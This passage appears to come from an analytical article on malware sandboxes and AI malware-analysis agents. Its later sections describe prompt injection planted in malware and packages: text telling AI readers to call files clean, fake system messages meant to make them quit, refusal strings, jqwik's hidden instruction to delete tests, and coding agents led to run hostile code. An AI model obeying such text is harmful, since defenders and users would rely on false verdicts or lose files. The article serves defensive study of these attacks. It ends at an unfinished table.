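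Obfuscation is analysts' most common complaint, even though it is one of the two most studied problems. Yong Wong and colleagues suggest that something keeps the research tools from reaching working analysts, and recommend finding out what it is.

The interviews don't show that sandbox evasion is nearly solved, because analysts were asked which technique they found most challenging, and they can only be challenged by evasion they notice. If a sample does nothing and the analyst moves on, she won't remember it as difficult. The interviewees were also experts with the time and skill to open a debugger. An automated system that relies on the sandbox report alone has no such fallback, and neither does an agent unless somebody has given it the tools and a reason to use them.

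Even these experts wanted better sandboxes. One said a short run is very effective for the first stage of an attack, but that the attackers may have to send the later stages themselves, which could take four days instead of four minutes. Another said he would wait longer for a tool that explored all the paths through a program.

### Four ways to expose hidden behaviour

One approach is to make the virtual machine harder to detect. Malware can detect monitoring tools that run inside the machine, so researchers move them outside and use the hypervisor to observe the machine's memory and activity. Network traffic is especially easy to record this way. The disadvantage is that outside tools collect raw data, which must then be matched to the program responsible. Alrawi and colleagues recommend keeping as few tools as possible inside the machine and giving random names to those that remain.

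A physical machine has no traces of virtualization. Nine of the 24 analysts move an evasive sample to a physical machine or to a sandbox with stronger defences. But a physical machine can still look unused, and malware may find the monitoring tools. Alrawi and colleagues cite research showing that simple profiling can identify physical sandboxes too.

With forced execution, the analyst overrides the malware's checks instead of trying to fool them. Fifteen of the analysts in the 2024 study do this by hand. They run the sample until it stops, find the check that stopped it, work out what result the check requires, and change the program or its memory so that it continues. Then they do the same at the next check. Five analysts sometimes save time by starting the program past the checks, although they may then have to supply data that the skipped code would have prepared.

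Forcing a program down a path can put it in a state it would never reach on a real computer, so it may crash or behave misleadingly. Yong Wong and colleagues see more promise in symbolic execution, which calculates what inputs would satisfy a check and so keeps the program in a valid state. Four of the analysts used a well-known tool for this, but another said it had very limited use in malware analysis.

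ABLE, the system in the bypass-rules paper, automates much of the manual routine. It gives a language model a record of the instructions that ran before a sample exited. The model writes rules for where the sandbox should intervene, another component corrects formatting errors in them, and the sandbox runs the sample again. If the sample still stops, the model gets a failure report and tries again. On 334 real samples, Sui and colleagues got past the evasion in 79% of cases, and almost 30% of those successes needed repeated attempts. ABLE also identified the malware's family 47% more often than existing platforms.

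A success in the 79% figure means only that a rule took effect and the sample ran further than before. The sample may not have gone on to show everything it could do. Some of the model's early rules were too general and crashed the program by matching the wrong code. But a language model can make many mistakes at this task without much harm, because the sandbox shows whether each rule worked and the analyst can discard the machine afterwards.

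The remaining approach is to run the sample several times under different conditions and compare the results. If it contacts a server on one machine but exits at once on another, the difference is suspicious even if the cause is unknown. Alrawi and colleagues describe one study that ran each sample 12 times in parallel, varying the monitoring method, installed software, user privileges and language settings. Another imitated a long infection by running samples for two minutes a day over 33 to 88 days, saving the machine's state between runs.

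Fewer than 20% of the behaviour studies in the review ran their malware more than once. Comparing machines will also miss a sample that detects something common to every machine in the lab, because it won't show its malicious behaviour on any of them.

### How much a quiet run tells the analyst

Alrawi and colleagues tested how much the environment matters by running each of 1,471 recent samples from eight malware families in two sandboxes. One was configured according to their guidelines, and the other had little more than default settings. They knew from source code and manual analysis what each family should do, so they could tell when expected behavior was missing.

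On average, the configured sandbox recorded malicious network activity from about 4.5 times as many samples as the default sandbox. For the password stealer Agent Tesla, 47.5% of samples produced such activity in the configured sandbox and none did in the default one. One sandbox was a commercial product and the other was free, open-source software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of configuration. It does show that the same malware can look active in one sandbox and harmless in another.

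Even the better sandbox missed a lot. Only 26.5% of the samples of Formbook, the program that the Japanese analysts studied, produced malicious network activity. The researchers found that 70.5% failed to run because of their defences against analysis. Results for another family, BlackNET, were almost as poor because 72% of its samples crashed. They lacked other software they needed or didn't work with Windows 10. An analyst who sees nothing happen therefore can't assume that the sample is either safe or evasive.

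Alrawi and colleagues cite a study of 1.6 million malware samples in which as many as 62% showed no activity in the sandbox. They suggest that the environment may have been partly responsible.

Suppose a company uses a sandbox to judge 1,000 unknown files, 100 of which are malicious. Of the malicious files, 40 do something suspicious and 60 do not. The 900 harmless files also do nothing suspicious.

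| | Suspicious behaviour | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The analyst now picks one of the 960 quiet files. The probability that it is malicious is 60/960, or 6.25%, down from 100/1,000, or 10%, before the run. The sandbox was useful for finding 40 malicious files with no false alarms, but a quiet run is only weak evidence that a file is benign.

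A quiet run is stronger evidence that a file is harmless when the sandbox misses less malware. If only five of the 100 malicious files had stayed quiet, the probability that a quiet file was malicious would have fallen to 5/905, or about 0.6%. That probability also depends on what share of the files are malicious to begin with. An analyst who sees only files already flagged as suspicious might find that half of them are malicious. Of 1,000 such files, with the same 60% miss rate, 300 of the 500 malicious ones would stay quiet alongside the 500 harmless ones, so a quiet file would still have a 37.5% chance of being malicious.

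Running the 960 quiet files in a second sandbox may help. If it also misses 60% of malicious files, independently of the first, 36 of the 60 malicious files will stay quiet in both. The probability that a quiet file is malicious then drops to 36/936, or about 3.8%. But if the malicious files stay quiet in both sandboxes for the same reason, such as an expiry date or a missing control server, all 60 remain and the probability is still 6.25%. A second run therefore helps most when it changes the conditions that might have kept the sample quiet.

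A sandbox run that shows no malicious behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, and an analyst should not clear the file on that basis alone. She can report that the sample showed no malicious behaviour in two minutes on a particular machine with a particular network connection. She usually has to read the code as well before she can call the file harmless.

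## How well AI agents analyse malware in tests

Several companies and research groups have built AI agents to do some of this reading and have published tests of their accuracy. The publications usually state whether the agent could run the sample as well as read it, but rarely describe how it used that ability.

### How Project Ire reaches a verdict

Microsoft's August 2025 announcement, *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, describes a prototype agent that decides whether a program is malicious. The agent receives the file with no information about its origin or purpose. Conventional tools first identify the file type and the parts worth examining, then reconstruct the order in which the program's instructions can run. A language model works through the program one function (a block of code that does a particular job) at a time, calling further tools as needed.

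Each result goes into what Microsoft calls a "chain of evidence", a log that shows which findings led to the verdict. The agent can also call a validator, which checks the claims in the agent's report against this log and against statements written by Microsoft's reverse engineers. In one test the agent correctly found that a program shut down antivirus software, but it described another function as a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the report included that label.

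Project Ire can read a sample's code with several decompilers and observe the sample running in sandboxes that analyse a computer's memory. The model chooses which tool to call, but Microsoft does not report how often it chose a sandbox.

### From percentages to files

Microsoft tested Project Ire twice and reported three measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean files that it flags. A system that flags only the most obvious malware can have high precision but very low recall.

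One test of Project Ire used Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get past security controls, and the clean ones from Windows Update. Project Ire had a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 2%.

The other test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were waiting for an expert. All were newer than the language models' training data. Precision was 0.89 and the false-positive rate was 4%, but recall was only 0.26.

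Microsoft did not publish the numbers of files behind these rates, but the rates are enough for an estimate. If *M* of the 4,000 hard files were malicious, Project Ire caught 0.26*M* of them and wrongly flagged 0.04 × (4,000 − *M*) clean ones. A precision of 0.89 means that the wrongly flagged files made up 11% of everything it flagged:

0.04 × (4,000 − *M*) = 0.11 × [0.26*M* + 0.04 × (4,000 − *M*)]

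This gives an *M* of about 2,200. Because Microsoft rounded the rates, the true number could be between about 2,000 and 2,400. The same calculation works for the drivers, scaled here to 1,000 because Microsoft doesn't give the total.

| | Drivers (per 1,000) | Hard files (about 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, caught | 450 | 580 |
| Malicious, missed | 90 | 1,640 |
| Clean, wrongly flagged | 10 | 70 |
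| Clean, correctly passed | 450 | 1,710 |
| Chance that a file it passed is malicious | 17% | 49% |

On the hard files, a benign verdict was very weak evidence that a file was safe. About 55% of all the files were malicious, as were 49% of those that Project Ire judged benign. A malicious verdict was much more useful, because nearly nine in ten were correct. Microsoft could reasonably act on the roughly 650 files that the agent flagged and leave the rest to its analysts.

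The precision figure depends heavily on the share of files that are malicious. If only 100 of 10,000 files were malicious and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, Project Ire would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 396 clean files, so its precision would be about 6%. Most tests of this kind use roughly equal numbers of malicious and clean files, a much higher share of malware than on an ordinary office computer.

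Vendors also choose which results to publicise. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page, which describes plans to include the system in its Defender security software, repeats the precision and recall for drivers but leaves out the results for the hard files. The original announcement did report the recall of 0.26 on those files, though nothing obliged Microsoft to publish it.

### A backdoor that most scanners missed

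Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes a single case in more detail. LOTUSLITE is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers remote access to a computer, and the security company Acronis had already described it. Researchers searched the scanning site VirusTotal for files that behaved similarly and found one that was not on Acronis's list. Only one of 72 scanners flagged it on May 28, and seven of 70 did a week later.

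The researchers gave Project Ire the file without any background and let it use only its decompiler-based tools. In one run, it classified the file as malicious and described how the program installs itself, communicates with its server and starts again when the user logs in. It did not mention LOTUSLITE, and the researchers linked the file to that malware afterwards by comparing Project Ire's report with the one from Acronis.

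Project Ire also handled a misleading function name well. The name suggested that the function interfered with network traffic at a low level, but its code only set the program to start at login. The agent called the name suspicious without claiming that the program intercepted traffic. Microsoft points out that a less thorough agent might have reported the interception as fact, leading defenders to look for behaviour that might not exist.

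This case shows that an agent restricted to reading can recognise malware that most scanners miss. But it is one success, on a file the researchers picked because it resembled known malware, so it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

### Identifying the attackers' techniques

An analyst learns little from a verdict about what a program does to its victims. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes TTPDetect, a system that looks for techniques listed in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It reads decompiled code and cannot run the sample. The researchers chose this design partly because malware can evade a sandbox. One of their examples disables security software only when running inside a protected browser, so an ordinary sandbox run might never reveal this behaviour.

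A compiled program may contain thousands of functions, and the catalogue has more than 200 techniques, so checking every combination would cost too much. TTPDetect works in three steps:

- A model gives each function a descriptive name and a short summary, because malware authors usually strip out the original names.
- A text search and a deliberately generous model shortlist the functions that might use each technique. This removes about 86% of the combinations that the text search alone would leave.
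- An agent examines each remaining combination. It fetches related functions when it needs context, then works through a checklist for that technique.

Context matters because malware splits its work across many functions. One function in the test data collected browser cookies and saved them to a file. A model given only this function classified it as not preparing data for theft, because the function didn't send the file anywhere.

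Xuan and colleagues tested TTPDetect on malware whose source code had leaked, after labelling its functions by hand and compiling it without the original names. The system answered 2,534 yes-or-no questions about whether a given function used a given technique, and the correct answer was yes for 140. Precision and recall, averaged over 14 techniques, were both between 93% and 94%. When the researchers asked the model directly, without the rest of the system, precision was 72% and recall 68%. Most of the gain in recall came from fetching related functions, and most of the gain in precision came from the checklists.

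TTPDetect reported 95 techniques in eight real malware programs, and the researchers confirmed 83 of them (87%). Only two of the eight programs came with expert reports detailed enough to check for omissions, and the system found six of the seven techniques those reports listed. In one of the two programs, it also found sandbox evasion that the expert report had not mentioned. An analyst who knew that the program could evade sandboxes would be less inclined to trust a sandbox run that showed no malicious behaviour.

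These results are better evidence of careful reading than a verdict alone would be, but the model may have seen some of the leaked source code in training. The two programs with expert reports were newer than its training data, but they were only a small part of the test. All the programs were malware, so the test didn't measure how often TTPDetect would find attackers' techniques in legitimate software.

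### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A model can classify files accurately without understanding what they do. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tested six language models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. A fixed program extracted strings, headers and other static evidence from each file, and the models classified the file from that evidence. Their accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 96.2%.

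Choi then trained a simple classifier on five facts about each file: its processor type, its size, how random its bytes looked, whether it was packed and whether it had a digital signature. Without using any of the code or strings, the classifier was right 91.2% of the time and beat three of the six language models. It had a large advantage because Choi trained it on files from the same collection. But the collection was also easy to sort, since about 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones.

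The language models weren't relying only on such clues. On the 300 files where the simple classifier was least certain, its accuracy fell to 71%, while the models still scored 84% to 94%. Even so, accuracy above 90% on a collection like this is weak evidence that a model has worked out what a program does.

Choi also tried to make the verdicts easier to check. Each model listed specific claims about the program instead of giving a verdict directly, and a fixed formula turned those claims into a score. This lets an analyst see how each claim affected the verdict, and change the formula without running the model again. But the scores were less accurate than direct verdicts for all six models, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points. A company that wants verdicts it can audit may have to accept more mistakes, at least with this formula.

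AI models also depend on the decompiler, much as human analysts depend on their tools. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, gave five smaller models the decompiled code of 100 programs, half of them malicious. They used F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. GPT-5.4-mini scored 71.8% with one decompiler, 61.1% with another and 79.5% with both. Four of the five models did best with both. The models' main mistake was missing malware, and the second decompiler's output often revealed what the first had obscured.

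More than half of the malicious programs in this test came from Mirai, MyDoom and Carberp, which were written to get past human analysts and ordinary scanners, years before language models could usefully read code. Most of the other tests also use samples that were not written to mislead an AI, so their scores may overstate how well agents would analyse malware designed to mislead them.

### Obfuscation and protected malware

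*Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) tested how well language models detect vulnerabilities in code obfuscated by a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. Although the paper's subtitle refers to malware, the samples were 40 ordinary functions, 20 with a vulnerability and 20 without. With obfuscation, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 52.5%, little better than guessing. Gemini Flash 2.5's fell from 67.5% to 57.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 65% to 60%.

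In Böke and Torka's results, the three models together caught 46 of 60 vulnerable functions before obfuscation and 50 afterwards, which contradicts their statement that obfuscation made the models miss more. The models correctly passed 39 of 60 secure functions before obfuscation and only 18 afterwards. They seem to have treated confusing code as suspicious, which is a poor rule because legitimate companies also obfuscate their programs to protect them from copying.

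These models are now old, and the sample was tiny. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (September 2026), a much larger test, measures how well newer agents work out what a program does. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, including some malware, so that no model could recognise them from its training data. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with strong protection against analysis, and wrote about six tasks for each. According to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, the best of five models completed an average of 61.4% of the tasks per version, and completed every task for 31.5% of the versions.

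Malware was the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, completely solved 8% of the malware versions, and the other models solved 0% to 2%. According to the published scores for each version, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 117 of 192 tasks on unprotected malware but only 15 of 192 on protected malware. Some unprotected versions were easier for other reasons, but it still completed 16 of 24 tasks on the four that were otherwise compiled in the same way as the protected ones.

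Some of the zeros may reflect unfinished runs or refusals rather than a lack of skill. Vals AI gives no credit for runs that an agent fails to complete, and Xuan and colleagues note that models sometimes refuse to analyse malware when they see the whole program. Vals AI doesn't say whether refusals affected its results. It is still adding models, so the best score may rise soon.

Two other tests use tasks closer to an analyst's daily work. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* describes a test in which agents looked for backdoors that the software company Quesma had hidden in real server programs. The best models, from early 2026, found and located 49% of them. One, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs, while a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. The test had only 33 tasks, so this result is weak evidence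 that the model rarely raises false alarms, but a slightly lower detection rate looks worth accepting for fewer of them.

The security company SentinelOne built an eight-stage test from its own investigation of fast16, malware from 2005 designed to sabotage nuclear-simulation software. New evidence repeatedly contradicts earlier conclusions, so the agent has to notice that it was wrong. This comes closer to testing the judgement that experienced analysts find hard to explain than asking for a single verdict does. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six model families completed the investigation, and that both made real errors.

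Together, the 2026 results suggest that agents are already useful for reading ordinary compiled code and flagging malware that scanners miss. They are still unreliable on well-protected malware, and none of these tests supports treating an agent's benign verdict as proof that a file is safe.

### Who decides whether the sample runs

The systems differ in whether they can run a sample, and in who makes that choice.

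| System or test | What it can do | Who decides whether to run the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Project Ire, 2025 | Read, and use sandboxes | The model |
| Project Ire on the LOTUSLITE variant | Read only | The researchers, by limiting its tools |
| TTPDetect | Read only | The designers |
| Efe and Raina | Read only | The designers |
| Böke and Torka | Read only | The designers |
| MARS | Read, plus records of a run for 20 files | A fixed program |
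| SRE Bench | Read and run, inside a sandbox | The model |

The systems that only read code are designed so that they cannot run it. TTPDetect's investigating agent has two tools, one that fetches a function and one that fetches the functions that call it. Even if text in the sample led the model to try to run something, the agent would have no tool for doing so. The LOTUSLITE case shows that developers can impose the same limit on a more capable agent by removing some of its tools.

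SRE Bench lets the model choose between reading a sample's code and running it. Every agent gets decompilers, debuggers and tracing tools through a single command line, which it can use for both. The sandbox limits the damage, but nothing requires the agent to read first or to treat a run as a separate decision. The scores cover only the answers, so an agent that ran every sample immediately would get the same score as one that read the code first, if both answered correctly.

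These tests therefore can't show whether models keep reading code separate from running it when they have the choice, or how much accuracy an agent loses when it can't run anything. Choi added execution records for 20 files, but describes that comparison as too limited to estimate the benefit. The loss of accuracy is probably greatest for packed malware.

MARS gives the model evidence from running a sample without letting the model control the run. For those 20 files, a fixed program restored a virtual machine to a clean state, ran the sample for 60 seconds and passed the records to the model. If the run failed, the records marked the evidence as unavailable, and the model's instructions barred it from treating missing evidence as a sign that the program was harmless. This builds two of the analysts' habits, resetting the machine and distrusting a run that shows little activity, into software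 that the model can't override. But a 60-second limit would miss late behaviour like that of the Formbook sample in the Japanese study.

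## Malware that speaks to the AI reading it

Most samples in those tests came from authors who expected people or ordinary scanners to examine their work. Since early 2025, some malware authors have also included text for language models. These authors want the model to call the file safe, abandon the analysis, or do something on the user's computer. A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against the others.

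### A false verdict

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's research group Talos, surveys malware that contains messages to AI models. The earliest example, from January 2025, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment telling AI models that the script was harmless arithmetic. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. None of these scripts were variants of the original.

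Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) gave the first detailed public description of malware with an instruction for AI readers. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal that its author had named Skynet. The program looks for signs of a virtual machine, tries to read the user's private login keys and sets up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. It also contains text instructing any model that reads the code to drop its task and report that it has found no malware.

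Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, after making sure that the models had no access they could misuse. Both continued the analysis without giving the false verdict.

Skynet seems unfinished. It sets up resources that it never uses, and prints the data it collects to the screen instead of sending it to an attacker. Check Point Research could only speculate about why the author included the text, but expected more and better attempts. Sandboxes had led to hundreds of evasion techniques, and the company thought AI analysis would too.

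### An abandoned analysis

*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, describes a Mac backdoor that became public a year after Skynet. The program gives its operator a command line on the victim's computer and can collect browser data and the file where macOS keeps saved passwords. It also contains 38 fake system messages about failures that never happened. An AI tool that mistook them for messages from its own system might stop early, cut its report short or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS links the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

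On June 23, a month after the file reached VirusTotal, none of the site's static engines flagged it. Conventional scanners don't follow instructions written in English, so this isn't evidence that the fake messages work. SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model.

SentinelLABS also mentions two cases connected with Shai-Hulud, a malware family that steals developers' passwords and keys and spreads through public collections of software packages. In a variant called Hades, found in June 2026, the attackers placed text for AI readers ahead of the malicious code in several Python packages. Two security companies interpreted the text differently. StepSecurity, quoted in Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), described it as an instruction to report the package as clean. Socket thought it was probably meant to make the model refuse the task, according to SC Media's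 *mini shai hulud hades variant affects 23 pypi package versions*. Both may be right, since ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) notes that Socket found both fake system instructions and content likely to break a model's usage rules.

The other case is a refusal string, text designed to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing whatever contains it. SentinelLABS writes that the leaked source code of the Shai-Hulud worm contained one. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* places it in the GitHub account of someone who had copied the code and added to it. OX Security could not tell whether this person belonged to TeamPCP, the group behind the worm. Dataminr (2026), a threat-tracking company, nevertheless lists refusal strings among TeamPCP's methods.

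Better evidence comes from a test by the software company JFrog. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a Shai-Hulud file whose author had added text to set off a guardrail, a safety filter that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. JFrog gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them:

- Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in the chatbot, over the programming interface and in Claude Code.
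- Gemini's guardrail blocked it over the programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

Cohen saw some of the blocked responses as they were generated, and they were already pointing out the suspicious code when the guardrail replaced them with a refusal. The models had not misjudged the file, so a better model behind the same guardrail would have produced the same refusal.

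By September 2026, ESET had found the technique in an attack on a target in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had added text of this kind to a script that downloads further malware. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether the computer was running programs that human analysts use, and the group apparently now expects AI systems to read its code too.

### An action on the user's computer

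The clearest attempt to make an agent act came from the maintainer of a legitimate program, the Java testing library jqwik. Johannes Link considers generative AI unethical and had already barred AI-generated contributions. On May 25, 2026, he released a version that prints an instruction during each test run for AI agents to delete the project's jqwik tests and code.

The line disappears from an ordinary terminal before a person can read it, but it stays in the captured output that a coding agent receives. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Link says he hid the line because he didn't want to look at it himself. He also says he never concealed the change, and the release notes and user guide warned against using the library with coding agents. A user found the line two days later, after an automatic update, and removed jqwik from their project.

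The blog post *protestware for coding agents* (2026) compares this with earlier protests by maintainers. In 2022, one package overwrote files on computers with Russian and Belarusian addresses. By contrast, jqwik only prints text, and any harm depends on an agent treating the text as a command. Security scanners are poorly prepared for this because they look for network connections, file changes and hidden code, and the new version of jqwik does nothing unusual of that kind. It also came from the real maintainer through the normal release process, so a check of its origin would find nothing wrong.

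A sandbox might not help either. An agent needs the test output to do its work, so the output has to leave the sandbox. The files at risk are in the project folder, which a coding agent normally has permission to edit.

### Why reading exposes the model

Static analysis carries little risk for a human analyst. If a string in invoice.exe is an order addressed to her, she can quote it in her report and carry on. The rule of keeping reading separate from running depends on reading being this safe.

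A language model also reads the file without running it, but the file's text enters the same prompt as the user's request. The text has to influence the verdict for the verdict to be worth anything, so the developer needs the model to treat the text as evidence about the file and never as an instruction.

Cohen compares this to SQL injection, an attack on websites in which a database treats text a visitor typed as a command. Web developers can prevent that by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is analyzing as one stream, so its developers have no equally reliable fix.

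Whether an AI agent reads hostile code or runs it is therefore a poor guide to how much danger the agent is in. The table compares five ways of examining a single file that contains text written for a model.

| Who or what examines the file | Does the file run? | What the planted text could affect |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads it | No | Very little |
| A model without tools reads it | No | The verdict |
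| A model with a command line reads it | No | The verdict and whatever the command line can reach |
| A fixed program runs it in a sandbox and looks for known malicious behaviour | Yes | Nothing, because no model reads the text |
| A model reads the records of that run | Yes | The verdict and whatever the model's tools can reach |

Running the file in a sandbox without showing it to a model is safer against this threat than having a model read it. The sandbox still has to contain the program, so the analysts' rule about isolation remains necessary.

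Check Point Research's precaution before testing Skynet is consistent with this. An analyst can read Skynet's strings on a computer full of valuable files with little worry, but before a model reads them, someone has to consider what the model could do if it followed the instructions in them.

SentinelLABS advises developers to treat everything in a sample as hostile input, and to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model altogether. The second part is hard to apply widely, because a model can't explain strings it never receives, and a filter that removes everything suspicious would also remove much of the evidence.

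### How files mislead people

Malware authors have always tried to mislead the people who read their code, so it is easy to exaggerate the contrast with human analysts. The comment in the January 2025 script is an ordinary lie, and a careless person might believe it too. A person or a model can expose it by checking the code, which contains no such arithmetic. Project Ire exposed a misleading function name in the same way.

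Decoy code also has a long history. Skynet's author scattered calls to two functions through the program only to make its logic harder to follow. ESET describes a newer trick aimed at AI readers, in which a package's author put so much repetitive text ahead of the malicious script that a model might run out of context before reaching it. People also struggle with enormous files, but they can scroll past the repetition.

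Lies and decoys can waste an analyst's time or lead her to the wrong conclusion, but she is still trying to find out what the program does. An instruction in the malware changes the model's task if the model follows it. If Skynet's text had worked, the models would have stopped looking for malware.

Flaws in analysis tools, such as the antivirus flaws that NIST warns about, are a closer parallel, because they make reading malware risky for people too. But such a flaw usually affects particular versions of one tool, and an update can remove it, whereas language models in general can mistake text for instructions. Training may make this less likely, but no update has removed the problem.

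Attackers can also tamper with a tool before the analyst installs it. Zscaler reports that in March 2026 TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Organisations that installed it automatically without specifying a version ran the attackers' program instead. Analysts can guard against this by controlling where their tools come from, but this does not stop planted text, which arrives in the sample they have chosen to examine.

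When a malicious file makes a decompiler produce misleading output, the analyst's judgement remains intact, and she can open the file in another tool if the output looks wrong. In a simple AI agent, the same model picks the tool, reads the output and writes the verdict, so one piece of text may affect all three steps.

People sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, as researchers did in the North Korean campaign of 2021, but those attackers first had to win the researchers' trust. An analyst who finds instructions inside a malware sample already knows not to trust its author.

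These parallels show that the analysts' rule always had exceptions. Reading is dangerous for a person when a tool has a flaw or an attacker has won her trust, while a model is exposed whenever it reads text an attacker controls.

### Why a refusal can't count as a pass

The three aims need different defences. An attacker who wants a false verdict has to change the model's conclusion, so a second opinion from a system that doesn't read the text can help. Other attackers want the agent to take an action, and several disclosed attacks have led review agents to run the code they were checking. These attacks need an agent that can carry out the action, so removing tools or permissions helps. Making the model abandon the analysis is easier in one respect, because the attacker needs neither a wrong answer nor a powerful agent, only a scanner that lets files through when the model gives no answer.

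Suppose a company uses a model to scan 10,000 packages, 100 of them malicious. In 30 of the malicious packages, attackers have added text that makes the model refuse to analyse them. The model also refuses to analyse 20 harmless packages, perhaps because they contain biological data that triggers its guardrail.

| | Model refuses | Model gives a verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 70 | 100 |
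| Harmless | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

In this invented example, only 1% of all the packages are malicious, but 30 of the 50 packages the model refuses (60%) are. If the company counts a refusal as a pass, it lets all 30 through. It can catch them by sending the 50 refused packages for further examination, with little extra work. Once attackers learn that a refusal leads to approval, they have a strong reason to add the same text to the other 70 malicious packages.

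Zscaler recommends escalating any file that a scanner refuses to analyse. Cohen calls a refusal a null result and says the file should then go to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Those methods often don't need a model. For example, the Shai-Hulud package that JFrog tested supposedly contained only type definitions (descriptions of data that have no reason to run), yet it ran code on installation. A simple rule can catch that mismatch. Socket also found that ordinary detection methods still worked on Hades.

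The harness can enforce the rule by keeping a file blocked until some method has produced a complete analysis. Outright refusals are easy to recognise, but the fake failures in macOS.Gaslight could also lead a model to submit a short report that looks finished, so the harness should check how much of the file the model examined. Choi applied similar caution to failed sandbox runs in the MARS system.

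Planted text should also count as evidence against the file, even if the model ignores it. It doesn't prove that the file is malware, since jqwik contains such text and steals nothing, and a tool for detecting prompt injection would probably include examples. A person may have to decide what the text is for, but the scanner should at least report it.

ESET warns that attackers might try to cause delays by steering agents towards steps that need human review. A company that sends every refusal to the same few analysts could end up with a long queue, so it makes sense to try automated methods first. Even a long delay is usually better than installing an unexamined package.

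### How often it works

Neither the Skynet report nor the macOS.Gaslight report shows how often planted text defeats the tools that companies use. Check Point Research tried one sample on two models that are now old. Failure in that test doesn't show that a better-written attempt would also fail, or that the same text would fail against a weaker model.

Published cases also give a distorted picture of how often planted text works. If it works perfectly, the scanner marks the file as clean and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Researchers are more likely to find attempts that failed or that a different tool caught.

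A sample on VirusTotal may never have reached a victim. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks studied 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12, about 3%, had reached computers in real use. The samples were linked to AI in various ways, so the 3% figure can't be applied to text written for AI readers, but it is a reason not to count every discovery as an attack. Skynet may have been an experiment, but UAC-0099 used its script against a real target and the Hades packages were publicly available.

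Fetterman's Talos survey provides the best estimate of how well the text works. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, and the average across all techniques was presumably lower. A company's scanner may also combine a model with other checks that would catch the same file. Even so, a one-in-three chance is attractive to an attacker because the text takes almost no effort to add.

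Adding the text also carries a risk for the attacker. Fetterman points out that it has to be in plain language for a model to read it, so defenders can always detect it. Detection is easy when attackers copy the same comment, as they did in the nine scripts. New wording is harder to find with a simple search, and jqwik shows that many existing tools don't check for such text at all.

Laboratory work confirms that the danger extends beyond crude comments. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) used planted text to mislead AI reverse-engineering tools about what small test programs did, though they expect a human analyst would easily notice the text.

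How a company sets up its scanner may matter as much as which model it uses. In JFrog's test, Gemini caught the malware in one setting and returned nothing in another. Cohen expects such results to change as companies adjust their guardrails, so a scanner that passes a test now may fail it later. A company can measure its exposure by scanning known malware with and without planted text, and repeating the comparison after each update. JFrog did not report a run without the planted text, so we can't tell from its test exactly how much difference the text made.

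## Disclosed cases of review agents running the code they were checking

Planted text can do the most damage when the model that reads it can also run shell commands. Between June and September 2026, three groups of researchers showed coding agents, or the software around them, running hostile code when a user had only asked them to check, open or set up a project.

### Three disclosures

In July, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that an attacker could lead Claude Code and Codex to run a hostile program during a security review, in the modes where a classifier approves actions instead of a person. In September, the company Manifold Security reported that opening a repository in any of several coding agents could run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the repository. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports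 that in June, Mozilla's AI security programme 0DIN demonstrated that a repository with no obviously malicious content could lead Claude Code to compromise a developer's computer.

According to Tom's Hardware, 0DIN's researchers asked the agent to set up the project, so this was not strictly a review. The case belongs here because a review of the same repository would probably have found nothing wrong.

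| What the user was doing | What started the hostile code | Missing precaution |
|---|---|---|
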